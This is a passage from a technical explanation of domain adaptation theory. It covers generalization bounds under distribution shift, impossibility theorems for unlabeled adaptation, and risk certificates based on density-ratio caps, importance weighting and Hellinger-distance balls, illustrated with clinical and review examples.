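A richer class of models contains classifiers that are better at telling samples of P from samples of Q, so it makes the discrepancy larger. Redko, Morvant and colleagues illustrate this in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (2020) with two mixed sets of points, which a linear classifier fails to separate but a nonlinear one separates fairly well. If the class can memorize any finite sample, one of its classifiers will separate the two samples perfectly as long as no input repeats, so the estimated discrepancy will be 1 even if P and Q are identical.

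### The price of covering every model

The sampling term depends on the richness of the class of models, which Ben-David and colleagues measure by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split some sets of three points in all eight ways but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. Linear classifiers that use n measurements have VC dimension n + 1. The number of adjustable parameters doesn't always indicate the VC dimension, which is infinite for classifiers based on a sine wave whose frequency is the only parameter.

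For VC dimension v, m unlabeled inputs from each side and confidence 1 − δ, the sampling term is

s = 4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

With v = 1,000, a million inputs from each side and 95% confidence, s is about 0.68. Even for a model with no training errors, no measured divergence and a joint error of zero, the bound would guarantee only an error rate of at most 68%, which is higher than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

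The published theorem is looser than its proof requires. The proof estimates d to within s but then uses only half of d, so the 4 could be a 2, which would reduce the term to 0.34. Reducing it to one percentage point would still take about 1.8 billion inputs from each side. A VC dimension of 1,000 is also small. It is that of a linear classifier with 999 measurements, while modern neural networks have millions or billions of parameters and usually far larger VC dimensions. At a VC dimension of a million, the published term for a million inputs would be above 21, which would make the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

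The allowance without shift was only 1.2 points for 10,000 labeled cases because it covered a single model. The sampling term here has to cover every pair of models in the class at once, including pairs no developer would train.

### What Mansour and colleagues added

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced the name "discrepancy" and extended the idea beyond yes-or-no answers by replacing the rate of disagreement with the average loss between two models' outputs. Their bound works for any loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, such as the average error in milligrams of a program that recommends doses. They also replaced the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on the sampled inputs. This usually makes the sampling term smaller, because Rademacher complexity depends on the actual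 data instead of the worst possible data.

Their bound also avoids counting the same error several times. Let h_P be the best model in the class for the training distribution and h_Q the best for deployment. Then

R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h_Q) + D_P(f, h_P) + disc + D_P(h_P, h_Q)

Suppose the developer trained a model that is best for both distributions and errs on 5% of cases in each. Mansour and colleagues' bound gives 5% plus the discrepancy. Ben-David's gives 15% plus the discrepancy, because it adds the 5% once for the model's training risk and twice more through λ. Neither bound is always smaller. Mansour and colleagues' bound also requires labeled cases from deployment, because the certifier can't find h_Q or its risk without them.

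Mansour and colleagues then proposed reweighting the training cases to make the discrepancy as small as possible. Reweighting can't make up for missing inputs. If 30% of deployment inputs fall in a region with no training cases, and two models in the class disagree on exactly the inputs in that region, the discrepancy stays at 0.3 or more under any weighting.

### What a certifier can know

| Term | What the certifier needs | The obstacle |
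|---|---|---|
| Training risk | A labeled held-out sample from P | Only the cost of the labels |
| Discrepancy | Unlabeled inputs from P and Q | Finding the best sorter is often computationally intractable |
| Sampling term | Sample sizes and the VC dimension | None, but the term is enormous for rich classes |
| Joint error λ | Labeled cases from Q | Anyone with enough of these could measure the deployment risk directly |

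Estimates of the discrepancy tend to be too low, which can make the error bound too low as well. Ben-David and colleagues couldn't search all pairs of models, so they trained a linear classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. Its accuracy gives a lower limit on the discrepancy, but the bound needs an upper limit. If the classifier fails to tell the inputs apart, they may be alike, or the search may have missed a better classifier.

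The joint error, λ, is even harder to estimate, because unlabeled inputs give no information about it. For example, a hospital's new definition of sepsis might reverse the label on 10% of charts without changing the charts themselves. The discrepancy is then zero, and the unlabeled charts look the same as they would if λ were zero. But any model is wrong on each relabeled chart under either the old definition or the new one, so its two risks add up to at least 10% and λ is at least 0.1. A model that was perfect under the old definition is now wrong on 10% of charts, the maximum the bound allows.

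λ can also be large when no correct answer has changed. Suppose that the answer is "yes" for inputs between 0 and 1 and "no" for all others, and that the class contains only single cutoffs. Training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, so "yes above 0" is perfect. Deployment inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2, so "yes below 1" is perfect. But no single cutoff does well on both, and λ is 0.5. A class that allowed two cutoffs would bring λ down to zero. In general, enlarging the class can lower λ but can never lower the discrepancy, and it raises the sampling term.

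In practice, people use what they know about the task to argue that λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchenware and clothing, using a linear classifier that predicted whether a review was positive from 1,600 common words and phrases. They treated λ as negligible on the grounds that reviewers praise every product in much the same words. This is plausible, although some words are positive for one product and negative for another, as "unpredictable" is for a thriller and a toaster. Nobody can test the assumption without labeled reviews of the new product.

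In the experiment, the estimated distance was still useful for comparing sources of training data. The further a product's reviews were from clothing reviews, the more errors a classifier trained on them made on clothing. But the bound could not serve as a certificate, because the distance alone was well above one half for books and DVDs, and Ben-David and colleagues wrote that they had much too little data for meaningful numbers. They also used the theory to work out when old data stop being worth using. For a classifier of this size and a total divergence of 0.715, by the bound, the developer does best to ignore the old data entirely after collecting about 3,130 labeled cases from deployment, even if the supply of old data is unlimited.

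Later researchers replaced the divergence with many other distances, but most of their bounds still contain a term like λ. The survey by Redko and colleagues lists 24 groups of bounds and marks 16 as containing a term that can't be estimated from the available data. Some of the others rely on different knowledge, for example that the deployment distribution is a mixture of several known training distributions.

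### A sharper bound that keeps λ

The most recent improvement removes a different term. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) starts from the observation that the classical bound counts the class's training error twice. If opt is the lowest training risk in the class, the best available guarantee is opt + λ + disc, although λ already includes the training error of h*.

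Stavropoulos proposes to train for a different target, called shift multiaccuracy. The shift multiaccuracy error of a model f is the largest value, over all candidates g in the class, of

D_Q(f, g) − R_P(g)

If this error is near zero, f disagrees with each candidate on deployment inputs hardly more often than that candidate is wrong on training data. Computing it takes labeled training cases and unlabeled deployment inputs, but no deployment labels. The link to deployment risk takes one line. Applying the triangle inequality to h* gives

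R_Q(f) ≤ R_Q(h*) + D_Q(f, h*) ≤ R_Q(h*) + R_P(h*) + error = λ + error

Known training methods can reduce the shift multiaccuracy error to roughly the discrepancy, although the resulting model may have to choose some of its answers at random. The guarantee then becomes λ + disc, without the opt term. If P and Q are identical and the best model in the class errs on 10% of cases, λ is 20%, so the classical guarantee is 30% and the new one is 20%.

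Stavropoulos keeps λ because earlier impossibility proofs show that no method can avoid it in the worst case. Stavropoulos also warns against reweighting the training data to reduce the discrepancy, since this can increase λ by any amount and the developer cannot see the increase. The same work uses shift multiaccuracy to design learners that may reject a deployment distribution instead of giving a guarantee.

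### Bounds for the one model that matters

Many researchers regard all such bounds as too loose for deep networks. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, agree that the classical bounds are usually vacuous in practice, and argue that they are too conservative in two ways. The bounds cover every model in the class, although a certifier needs a bound for only one. They also allow for whichever correct answers would make the model's error largest, even though nobody chooses the correct answers to defeat the model.

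Rosenfeld and Garg begin with an exact equation. Let y be the true rule that assigns each input its correct answer, and suppose that it is the same in training and deployment. Since a model's risk is its rate of disagreement with y,

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [D_Q(f, y) − D_P(f, y)]

The part in brackets is the increase in risk that Zhao called Δ. It is unknown because we don't have y on deployment inputs, so Rosenfeld and Garg replace y with a "critic", a second classifier trained to agree with f on training inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on deployment inputs. If c is the resulting critic, their bound replaces the bracket with D_Q(f, c) − D_P(f, c) and adds a sampling term. With a million inputs each from training and deployment and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 68 in the classical bound.

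The improvement depends on the assumption that the true rule disagrees with f no more than the critic does, by the same measure. Rosenfeld and Garg restrict critics to linear classifiers on the network's internal features or its final scores for each answer. They argue that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the training data implies a low deployment error, a low error is more likely than a very complicated true rule. Their example uses circles and squares that a straight line separates. The deployment inputs lie off to one side, so a classifier can tell them apart from the training inputs perfectly, which makes the classical bound vacuous. But a straight line that still fits the training data can reverse the answers on only about half of the deployment inputs, so the new bound guarantees about 50% accuracy.

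Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tightened the bound further. Where training and deployment inputs overlap, the search for a critic rewards agreement and disagreement on the same inputs, which produces critics that are more hostile than necessary. Mishra and Liu stop rewarding disagreement there. In exchange, they assume that in the region of overlap f's errors contribute no more to its deployment risk than to its training risk. They compared the methods on image benchmarks and one set of online comments, with the following results for networks trained in the ordinary way:

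| Method | Average gap between predicted and true accuracy | Share of shifts where true accuracy was at least as high as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% |
| Thresholded confidence | 6.6 points | 29% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, from features | 28.4 points | 100% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, from final scores | 15.3 points | 99% |
| Mishra and Liu, from features | 25.4 points | 99% |
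| Mishra and Liu, from final scores | 11.9 points | 93% |

Methods based on the model's confidence come closest on average, but they overestimate accuracy most of the time, so they are unsuitable for a certificate. The disagreement bounds are far more reliable and, unlike the classical bounds, are informative for deep networks. But they are still loose. With an average gap of 28 points, a model that is right 90% of the time would get a certificate for 62%. Tightening the bounds also makes them less reliable. Mishra and Liu allowed a failure rate of 1%, but their tightest version failed on nearly 7% of shifts.

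Reliability also depends on how the developer trained the network. Some methods train a network until its internal features look the same for training and deployment inputs, so a critic that works on those features finds little disagreement whether or not the model is accurate. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that their assumption would often fail in this case, and with such networks the bound from final scores held for only 75% of shifts. A poor search for the critic can also make the bound too low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) explains that the search maximizes a substitute for disagreement, because disagreement itself is too hard to optimize. Unless the substitute is consistent, meaning that with enough data it leads to the same critic as maximizing disagreement itself, the search can settle on a critic that disagrees too little.

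λ is missing from Rosenfeld and Garg's bound only because they assume that the correct answers don't change. Mishra and Liu derive the general version, in which λ returns, and then set it to zero because computing it would take deployment labels. They consider a common rule realistic in most practical cases. In the hospital that changed its definition of sepsis, it would be badly wrong. The charts are the same before and after, so no critic can disagree with the model more often on the new ones. The bound would certify the old error rate plus a small sampling allowance, while the true rate had risen by 10 points.

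Even if the correct answers stay the same, the assumption about the critic is hard to check. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so a certifier who makes it has nearly assumed the conclusion. They offer a partial check that needs no labels, based on how quickly the critic learns to agree with the model on training inputs. The check can reveal that the class of critics is too narrow, but its result correlates only roughly with how tight the bound is.

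The main evidence for the assumption is therefore its record on benchmarks. Researchers assembled these from datasets that happened to have labels on both sides of the shift, not by randomly sampling the shifts that models encounter in use. A record of 99% on a random sample would be strong evidence, but nobody knows how a hospital's next change of patients or equipment compares with the benchmark shifts.

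## Why matching inputs is not enough: the impossibility theorems

The bounds for unlabeled deployment inputs all depend on an assumption about the correct answers in deployment, such as that λ is small. Under covariate shift, every input keeps its correct answer. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming covariate shift is too weak to replace that assumption for any method that uses no correct answers from deployment.

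### The two-worlds argument

Their proofs compare two possible worlds:

1. The certifier has labeled cases from training and unlabeled inputs from deployment, and nothing else.
2. Two worlds are possible that share the same training distribution and the same deployment inputs. In one world the correct answer to every deployment input is the opposite of what it is in the other.
3. The output of any procedure depends only on its data, so it produces the same model and the same certificate in both worlds.
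4. On each deployment input, the model is wrong in exactly one of the worlds, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

The model therefore errs on at least half of the deployment inputs in at least one of the two worlds, and any certificate for an error rate below 50% is false there. Unlimited data would not help, because it would show only what the two worlds have in common. A randomized procedure would not help either, because it would produce each possible output with the same probability in both worlds.

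The argument also works if the two worlds disagree on only a share u of the deployment inputs. The model's errors on that share add up to u across both worlds, so its error rate is at least u/2 in one of them. An assumption can improve the guarantee only by ruling out worlds until the remaining ones mostly agree.

### Fifty points on a line

A version of an example from Ben-David and colleagues shows how similar training and deployment inputs can look. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and each model in the class answers 1 below a single cutoff and 0 above it. The training inputs are 0.00, 0.02 and so on up to 0.98, all equally likely, and the correct answer to each is 1. The deployment inputs are 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99, and the correct answer to each is 0.

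A certifier who compares the inputs finds almost no difference. Every tenth of the line holds five training inputs and five deployment inputs, so the two histograms match exactly. The discrepancy is only 1/50, or 0.02. Two cutoffs disagree only on the inputs between them, and because training and deployment inputs alternate, any stretch of the line has at most one more of one kind than of the other. Packing the points more closely makes the discrepancy as small as we like.

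Covariate shift also holds, because no input's correct answer changes between the two distributions. They share no inputs, and a single rule (1 for even hundredths, 0 for odd ones) gives every answer in both. A developer who sees only 1s in training chooses a cutoff at 1, so the model answers 1 everywhere, which is right for every training case and wrong for every deployment case.

The classical bound still holds here because it includes λ, the lowest total of training and deployment error rates that any cutoff can achieve. A cutoff just above 0.98 achieves this minimum, with no errors in training and errors on 49 of the 50 deployment inputs, so λ is 0.98. The bound is therefore 0 + 0.02 + 0.98 = 100%, which equals the true error rate. If the deployment answers had all been 1, the certifier would have had the same data, but λ would have been 0 and the bound 2%.

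*A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) defines the "weak modulus of transfer", which is the quantity a certifier would need to limit. It is the worst deployment error among models whose training error is at most ε, with both errors measured relative to the best model in the class. Among cutoffs that are perfect in training, the modulus is 100% if the deployment answers are 0 and 2% if they are 1.

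Ben-David and colleagues point out that letting the two distributions overlap slightly, by giving each deployment input a very small chance of appearing in training, does not materially change the result. If that chance is one in a billion for each of the 50 inputs, a training set of a million cases has only a 5% chance of containing any of them. They also note that when the possible inputs far outnumber the samples, the same input will rarely appear in both the training and deployment samples, so almost any pattern of answers is consistent with covariate shift. Strictly speaking, even labeled cases from deployment can't refute covariate shift unless some inputs appear in both samples.

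### The two theorems

Ben-David and colleagues proved two theorems about methods that learn from labeled training cases and unlabeled deployment inputs. Both assume covariate shift.

The alternating points lead to the theorem that covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough. The class of models must have a VC dimension much smaller than the number of possible inputs, which is true of any class with a finite VC dimension if the inputs are infinite in number. Then, however small the divergence has to be, there are distributions on which every method can fail. For every method and every sample size, some set of correct answers makes the method's model err on at least half of the deployment inputs, with probability at least one half. (The probability arises because each possible sample leads to such a failure in at least one of the two worlds, so one of the worlds must account for at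 least half of the probability.)

Covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either. This result applies when the class behaves like a set of cutoffs on some part of the inputs, meaning that the regions where its models output "yes" are nested inside one another and there are more than two such regions. Again, at least half of the answers are wrong with probability at least one half.

By the classical bound, a small divergence and a small λ are together sufficient, whether or not covariate shift holds. Ben-David and colleagues call covariate shift "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting because it can't replace either assumption and adds nothing when both hold.

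### Reweighting can help or harm

Ben-David and colleagues show that reweighting the training cases to resemble deployment inputs can rescue one task and ruin another that looks identical.

Suppose that training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the correct answer is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. Deployment inputs are spread evenly from 0.9 to 1. The best single cutoff for the training distribution is 0.7, which errs only on the 10% of inputs above 0.9. A cutoff at 1 would err on 20%. Reweighting moves all the weight to the training cases above 0.9, where the answer is 1, and so produces a cutoff at 1. The deployment error then depends on answers that the developer can't see:

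| Method | Error if deployment answers are all 1 | Error if deployment answers are all 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 0% |
| Reweighted training | 0% | 100% |

The discrepancy is 0.9 in both cases, and λ is small in both (0.2 and 0.1).

The example is a slightly unfair test of reweighting. If the deployment answers are all 0, the answers for inputs above 0.9 have changed, and nobody claims that reweighting can handle concept shift. Ben-David and colleagues remove this objection by making training and deployment inputs alternate above 0.9, as in the earlier example. Then no input's answer changes, so covariate shift holds in both cases, but reweighting by region has the same effect as before. Shrinking the region above 0.9 and the adjacent region of 0s makes λ as small as we like, which proves the theorem about small λ.

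### More training data as a substitute

If every deployment input is also reasonably common in training, the two worlds can't stay indistinguishable forever, because enough labeled training cases will eventually reveal the answer to every input. In practice the number required can be hopeless. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, studied a learner with very favorable assumptions. Covariate shift holds, every input is at least half as frequent in training as in deployment, and the learner knows a class of VC dimension one that contains a perfect model for deployment. To reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner can still need

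√[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N]

cases, counting labeled and unlabeled ones together, where N is the number of possible inputs. With ε and δ both at 10%, inputs made of 30 yes-or-no measurements require about 25,000 cases. Inputs made of 100 such measurements require about 870 trillion.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that a random half of all inputs have the answer 1 and the rest have 0, and that training draws from all of them equally. Deployment inputs all come from one half, and the learner knows this but not which half. It can find out only when a deployment input matches a labeled training input. As with shared birthdays in a crowd, the first match tends to come when the samples are about as large as the square root of the number of possible inputs. Most of the sample can be unlabeled deployment inputs, which are usually cheaper to collect than labels.

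This theorem limits learning more than certification. If a model had low risk in training, its deployment risk could be at most twice as high, because no input is more than twice as frequent in deployment as in training. But in the example, a learner can't find such a model.

In other cases, no amount of labeled training data can replace a sample of deployment inputs. Ben-David, Urner and Shalev-Shwartz proved this in 2012 for developers who must choose a model from a fixed class, perhaps because the model has to be fast or easy to interpret. In *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (2013), Urner calls deployment data "indispensable" in this setting.

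For example, suppose the developer must use a single cutoff of the same kind as before, but the correct answer is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it. The best available models answer 1 everywhere or 0 everywhere, and each is wrong on half of the line. If two-thirds of the deployment inputs fall in the upper half, the first model errs on 33% of cases and the second on 67%. If two-thirds fall in the lower half, the rates are reversed. The developer could learn the correct answer to every input from a billion training cases and still not know which model to choose, while a few dozen unlabeled deployment inputs would usually be enough to decide.

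### Making the two domains look alike

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) showed that training a network until its internal features match across training and deployment can make λ large. Matching the features reduces the discrepancy term in the classical bound to zero, and doing well in training keeps the training error low, but the bound on deployment error is still high if λ is large.

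In their counterexample, training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is 1 above −0.5. Deployment inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 1 below 1.5. The rule "1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect for both, so λ is zero for any class that contains it. Suppose the network adds 1 to every training input and subtracts 1 from every deployment input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But the correct answer is now 1 above 0.5 in training and 1 below 0.5 in deployment. Any answer a model gives for a feature value is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. Its two error rates add up to 100%, so a model that is perfect in training is always wrong in deployment.

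The original task had no concept shift, but the network created one by giving the same features to inputs with different correct answers. For example, −0.25 and 1.75 both become 0.75. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), published at about the same time, also found that matching features is not enough, and analyzed the information a network loses when its transformation can't be reversed.

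Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound for cases where the proportion of each answer differs between the domains:

R_P(f) + R_Q(f) ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the distance between the proportions of correct answers in training and deployment, and d_Z is the distance between the feature distributions in training and deployment. Both are Jensen-Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z.

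For perfectly matched features, a simpler argument gives a stronger result. Suppose that 10% of patients have sepsis in the training hospital and 30% in the new one. If the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, the model must answer "sepsis" equally often in both. Its error rate in each hospital is at least the difference between the share of patients it labels "sepsis" and the share who have it, so the two error rates add up to at least 20%. A model with a 1% error rate in the training hospital would have an error rate of at least 19% in the new one. The published formula gives a minimum of only 2.3% for the sum, but it also covers imperfect matches. Neither argument explains the counterexample, because half of the correct answers there are 1 in both domains, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is zero in that case.

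They also trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and house numbers, using three datasets in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. On all four pairs of datasets they plotted, accuracy in the new domain rose quickly, peaked within about ten rounds of training, and then slowly fell while training accuracy kept rising. This is consistent with their theory but doesn't prove that the differing proportions caused the decline. A developer without labels from the new domain would not have known when to stop training.

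### Whether nature is smoother than the proofs

Correct answers that alternate every hundredth of the way along a line would be unusual in practice. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) object that worst-case analyses give too much importance to "hard but rare" cases. Ben-David and colleagues themselves write that adaptation clearly works in practice. Their theorems are compatible with this because they concern what follows from certain assumptions, not how often models fail.

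The alternation is contrived, but real training data also have gaps. Hospital records from before COVID-19 could not show whether infected patients' vital signs would imply the usual risk of sepsis. Covariate shift held in either case, since no earlier chart recorded the infection. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) suggests that distributions with no real overlap are likely common in practice, because complex data tend to be highly structured. According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), a guarantee under covariate shift also requires either overlapping inputs or a known mathematical form for the rule that gives the correct answers.

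Smoothness is a weaker substitute for a known form. It limits how quickly the correct answer can change from one input to the next. For yes-or-no questions, it can mean that inputs with opposite answers are always at least a certain distance apart. If that distance is 0.1, the alternating world is impossible. Every deployment input in that example is 0.01 away from a training input whose answer is 1, so its answer must also be 1, and the certifier can guarantee that the model makes no errors.

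Smoothness helps much less when each input has more measurements. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives an error bound for a learner that assigns each deployment input the answer of the nearest training case. Suppose that every measurement runs from 0 to 1, that inputs with opposite answers are at least 0.1 apart, and that training inputs are as dense as deployment inputs everywhere. The bound then falls to 10% with 160,000 labeled cases if each input has one measurement, about 180 million if it has two, and about 10^34 if it has ten.

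Ben-David also calls it "unrealistically optimistic" to assume that natural tasks have such clean gaps between opposite answers. A weaker version of this assumption, probabilistic Lipschitzness, allows a limited share of inputs to lie close to an opposite answer and adds that share to the error bound. It reflects the idea that boundaries between answers usually run through regions with few inputs.

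A certifier can test smoothness only in part. Two nearby training inputs with opposite answers would refute the strict version. But in the alternating example, all the training answers are 1, so the training data look smooth in both worlds. The guarantee requires smoothness between training inputs and deployment inputs, and only answers from deployment could refute that. The certifier also has to choose how to measure distance. A patient with a rare blood disorder may have a chart that differs from an ordinary one in a single entry, and the two charts would be close by most measures even if their correct answers differ.

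Dong and colleagues propose assigning a probability to each possible world and judging a learner by its average error over all of them. The best learner considers every rule that fits the training data and gives each input its most probable answer. This can show that transfer is easier than the distance between inputs suggests. In an example from *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, inputs lie on a circle, and a straight line through the center separates the two answers. If training inputs come from one quarter of the circle and deployment inputs from the opposite quarter, the training answers determine every deployment answer, because opposite points always have opposite answers. If deployment inputs come from the adjacent quarter, they are closer to the training data, but their answers are harder to predict. When all the training answers are the same, the line could cross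 the adjacent quarter anywhere, and even with unlimited data the best learner errs 25% of the time on average.

These results depend on the learner's initial probabilities, which no data could correct in the alternating example. Both worlds predict exactly the same observations, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them never change. A certifier who initially gives the alternating world a probability of 1% will still give it 1% after a billion cases. The model that always answers 1 then has an expected error rate of 1%, but its actual error rate is either 0 or 100%.

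Ben-David and colleagues wanted assumptions that a subject expert could judge, that mathematicians could state precisely, and that were strong enough to support a guarantee. They thought very few assumptions then in use met all three requirements. Ben-David's 2012 presentation still listed as an open question which assumptions make sense in practice.

The two-worlds argument no longer holds if the certifier can get correct labels for deployment inputs. In the alternating example, one labeled deployment case is enough to tell the worlds apart. If two worlds disagree on only 10% of deployment inputs, 29 randomly chosen labeled cases have a 95% chance of including at least one on which they differ.

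## Guarantees for shifts of limited size

A certifier who can't get labels from deployment can still offer a conditional guarantee if someone vouches that the shift is within a stated limit. The guarantee bounds the model's risk for every deployment distribution within that limit. The proof is often short, but finding someone who can justify the limit is hard.

### A cap on how much more frequent an input can become

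The density ratio w(x) is the frequency of an input x in deployment, q(x), divided by its frequency in training, p(x). The density ratio cap, W, is the largest value that w(x) takes. Let e(x) be the model's chance of being wrong on x. Under covariate shift, e(x) is the same before and after the shift, so

R_Q(f) = Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) w(x) e(x) ≤ W × Σ p(x) e(x) = W × R_P(f)

If W is 10, a model with a training risk of 2% has a deployment risk of at most 20%. For the held-out sample with 200 errors in 10,000 cases, the exact binomial upper limit on the training risk was 2.2%, so the deployment risk would be at most 22%, with 95% confidence.

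The bound has no term for joint error or for the richness of the model class, so it applies equally to a huge neural network and a linear classifier. Tightening it requires further information, because all of the model's errors might fall on inputs that become ten times as common. The bound also requires every deployment input to occur in training, so no finite W covered the first COVID-19 patients.

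### The worst tenth of the population

The same calculation bounds the error rate within subgroups. In a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the training population, no input can be more than ten times as frequent as it is in the whole population. The model's error rate is therefore at most 20% in every subgroup of that size, including those nobody has identified. Conversely, any deployment distribution with W = 10 could be a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the training population.

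The 20% figure allows for a subgroup that contains all of the model's errors. *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2021) considers only subgroups defined by chosen attributes, such as age and race. Suppose the model errs on 12% of cases in a group that makes up 5% of the population, on 4% in a group that makes up 15%, and on 1% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 2%. The worst possible tenth of the population then contains all of the 5% group and a third of the 15% group, and has an error rate of 8%.

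With many attributes, or continuous ones such as age, few cases share the same values, so these error rates are hard to measure directly. Li and colleagues split the held-out sample in two and use one half to train a second model that predicts the first model's loss from the attributes. On the other half, they average the highest tenth of the predicted losses, then swap the halves and average the two results. Their allowance for estimation error is inversely proportional to the subgroup's size, so the guarantees for small subgroups are weak. A developer can also set an acceptable error rate and look for the smallest subgroup size at which the model meets it. If 5% is acceptable in the example, the model passes for any subgroup that makes up at least a quarter of the population.

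For data on the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues suggest a subgroup size of 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. This is a sensible way to protect patients like those already in the data, but it doesn't show how much another hospital's patients will differ from them.

### Importance weighting and its cost

If the certifier knows the density ratio w(x) at every input, and not only its maximum, they can estimate the deployment risk instead of only bounding it. They do this by importance weighting, which multiplies each held-out case's loss by w(x). Suppose that patients over 80 make up 20% of the training distribution and 50% of the deployment distribution. Each older patient has a weight of 2.5 and each younger one a weight of 0.625. If the model errs on 5% of older patients and 1% of younger ones, its training risk is 1.8%, and the weighted average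 gives the correct deployment risk of 3%. The maximum ratio alone would give an upper bound of 2.5 × 1.8% = 4.5%.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate it. The effective sample size is the number of unweighted cases that would be about as informative. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formula, (Σw)² / Σw². Weights average 1 over the training distribution, so for n cases this is about n divided by the average squared weight. Since w² is never more than W × w, the average squared weight is at most W, and the effective sample size is at least about n/W. With W = 10, 10,000 cases have an effective sample size of at least about 1,000. The minimum occurs when a tenth of the cases have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of zero. In the example with older patients, 10,000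 cases have an effective sample size of 6,400.

Certifiers usually have to estimate the ratio, for instance by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability c of coming from deployment, the weight is proportional to c/(1 − c), which grows without bound as c approaches 1. When Tibshirani and colleagues used random forests for this, about 2% of the probabilities were exactly 1, which made the weights infinite, so they clipped all probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the theory assumes a ratio that is either bounded or exactly known, and proves guarantees for a method that truncates its estimates. Limits like these are still needed when the estimated ratio matches known deployment averages. According to *Anytime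 PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026), such a ratio can match the average of every chosen statistic and still take huge values on rare training cases.

Weighting for a change that doesn't affect the model's errors adds noise without correcting anything. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) therefore computes the weights from a learned summary of each input, meant to keep what matters for prediction. If the summary leaves out something relevant, the estimate is biased. If the correct answers for the same inputs have changed, weighting can make a model worse, as the impossibility proofs showed.

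### Why the cap fails with many features

Suppose each input consists of 100 independent yes-or-no features, and each "yes" becomes 1.1 times more frequent in deployment. An input with 100 yeses becomes 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times more frequent. With W that large, the bound is useless for any model that errs more than about once in 13,800 training cases, and 10,000 held-out cases might have an effective sample size below one. To keep W at 10, each "yes" could become only 1.023 times more frequent. W grows more slowly when features are correlated, but images and documents have far more than 100 features.

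The cap exaggerates this particular shift, because an input with 100 yeses almost never occurs. If each "yes" rises from 50% to 55%, the average squared weight is only 1.01^100, or about 2.7, so 10,000 cases are still worth about 3,700. The average squared weight also gives a better bound, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

R_Q(f) ≤ √(average of w² × R_P(f))

For a training risk of 2%, this bound is about 23%. But the average squared weight also grows exponentially with the number of features. With 1,000 features, it is about 21,000, which makes the bound useless too.

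Researchers who compare treated and untreated patients face a similar problem, because their methods often require the ratio to stay between an upper and a lower limit. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) proves that this requirement becomes more restrictive as the number of measurements grows. Even a single measurement violates it if the measurement follows a bell curve in each group and the two curves differ, because the ratio then approaches zero or infinity in the tails. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that recording more about each patient makes it more plausible that no hidden factor distorts the comparison, but less plausible that the groups overlap. A certifier faces the same tradeoff, because covariate shift is more plausible when the input includes everything that affects the answer, but every added measurement can raise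 W.

### Certificates for every nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimization replaces the cap with a distance between distributions. The certifier chooses a distance and a radius, then bounds the worst risk over the "ball" of all distributions within that radius of P. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, made this practical for large neural networks by using the Hellinger distance H, where

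H² = 1 − Σ √(p(z) q(z))

Here z runs over all possible cases, and p and q are their frequencies in training and deployment. H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Because a case includes its correct answer, the ball contains some concept shifts as well as covariate shifts. It also contains distributions with a few inputs that never occurred in training.

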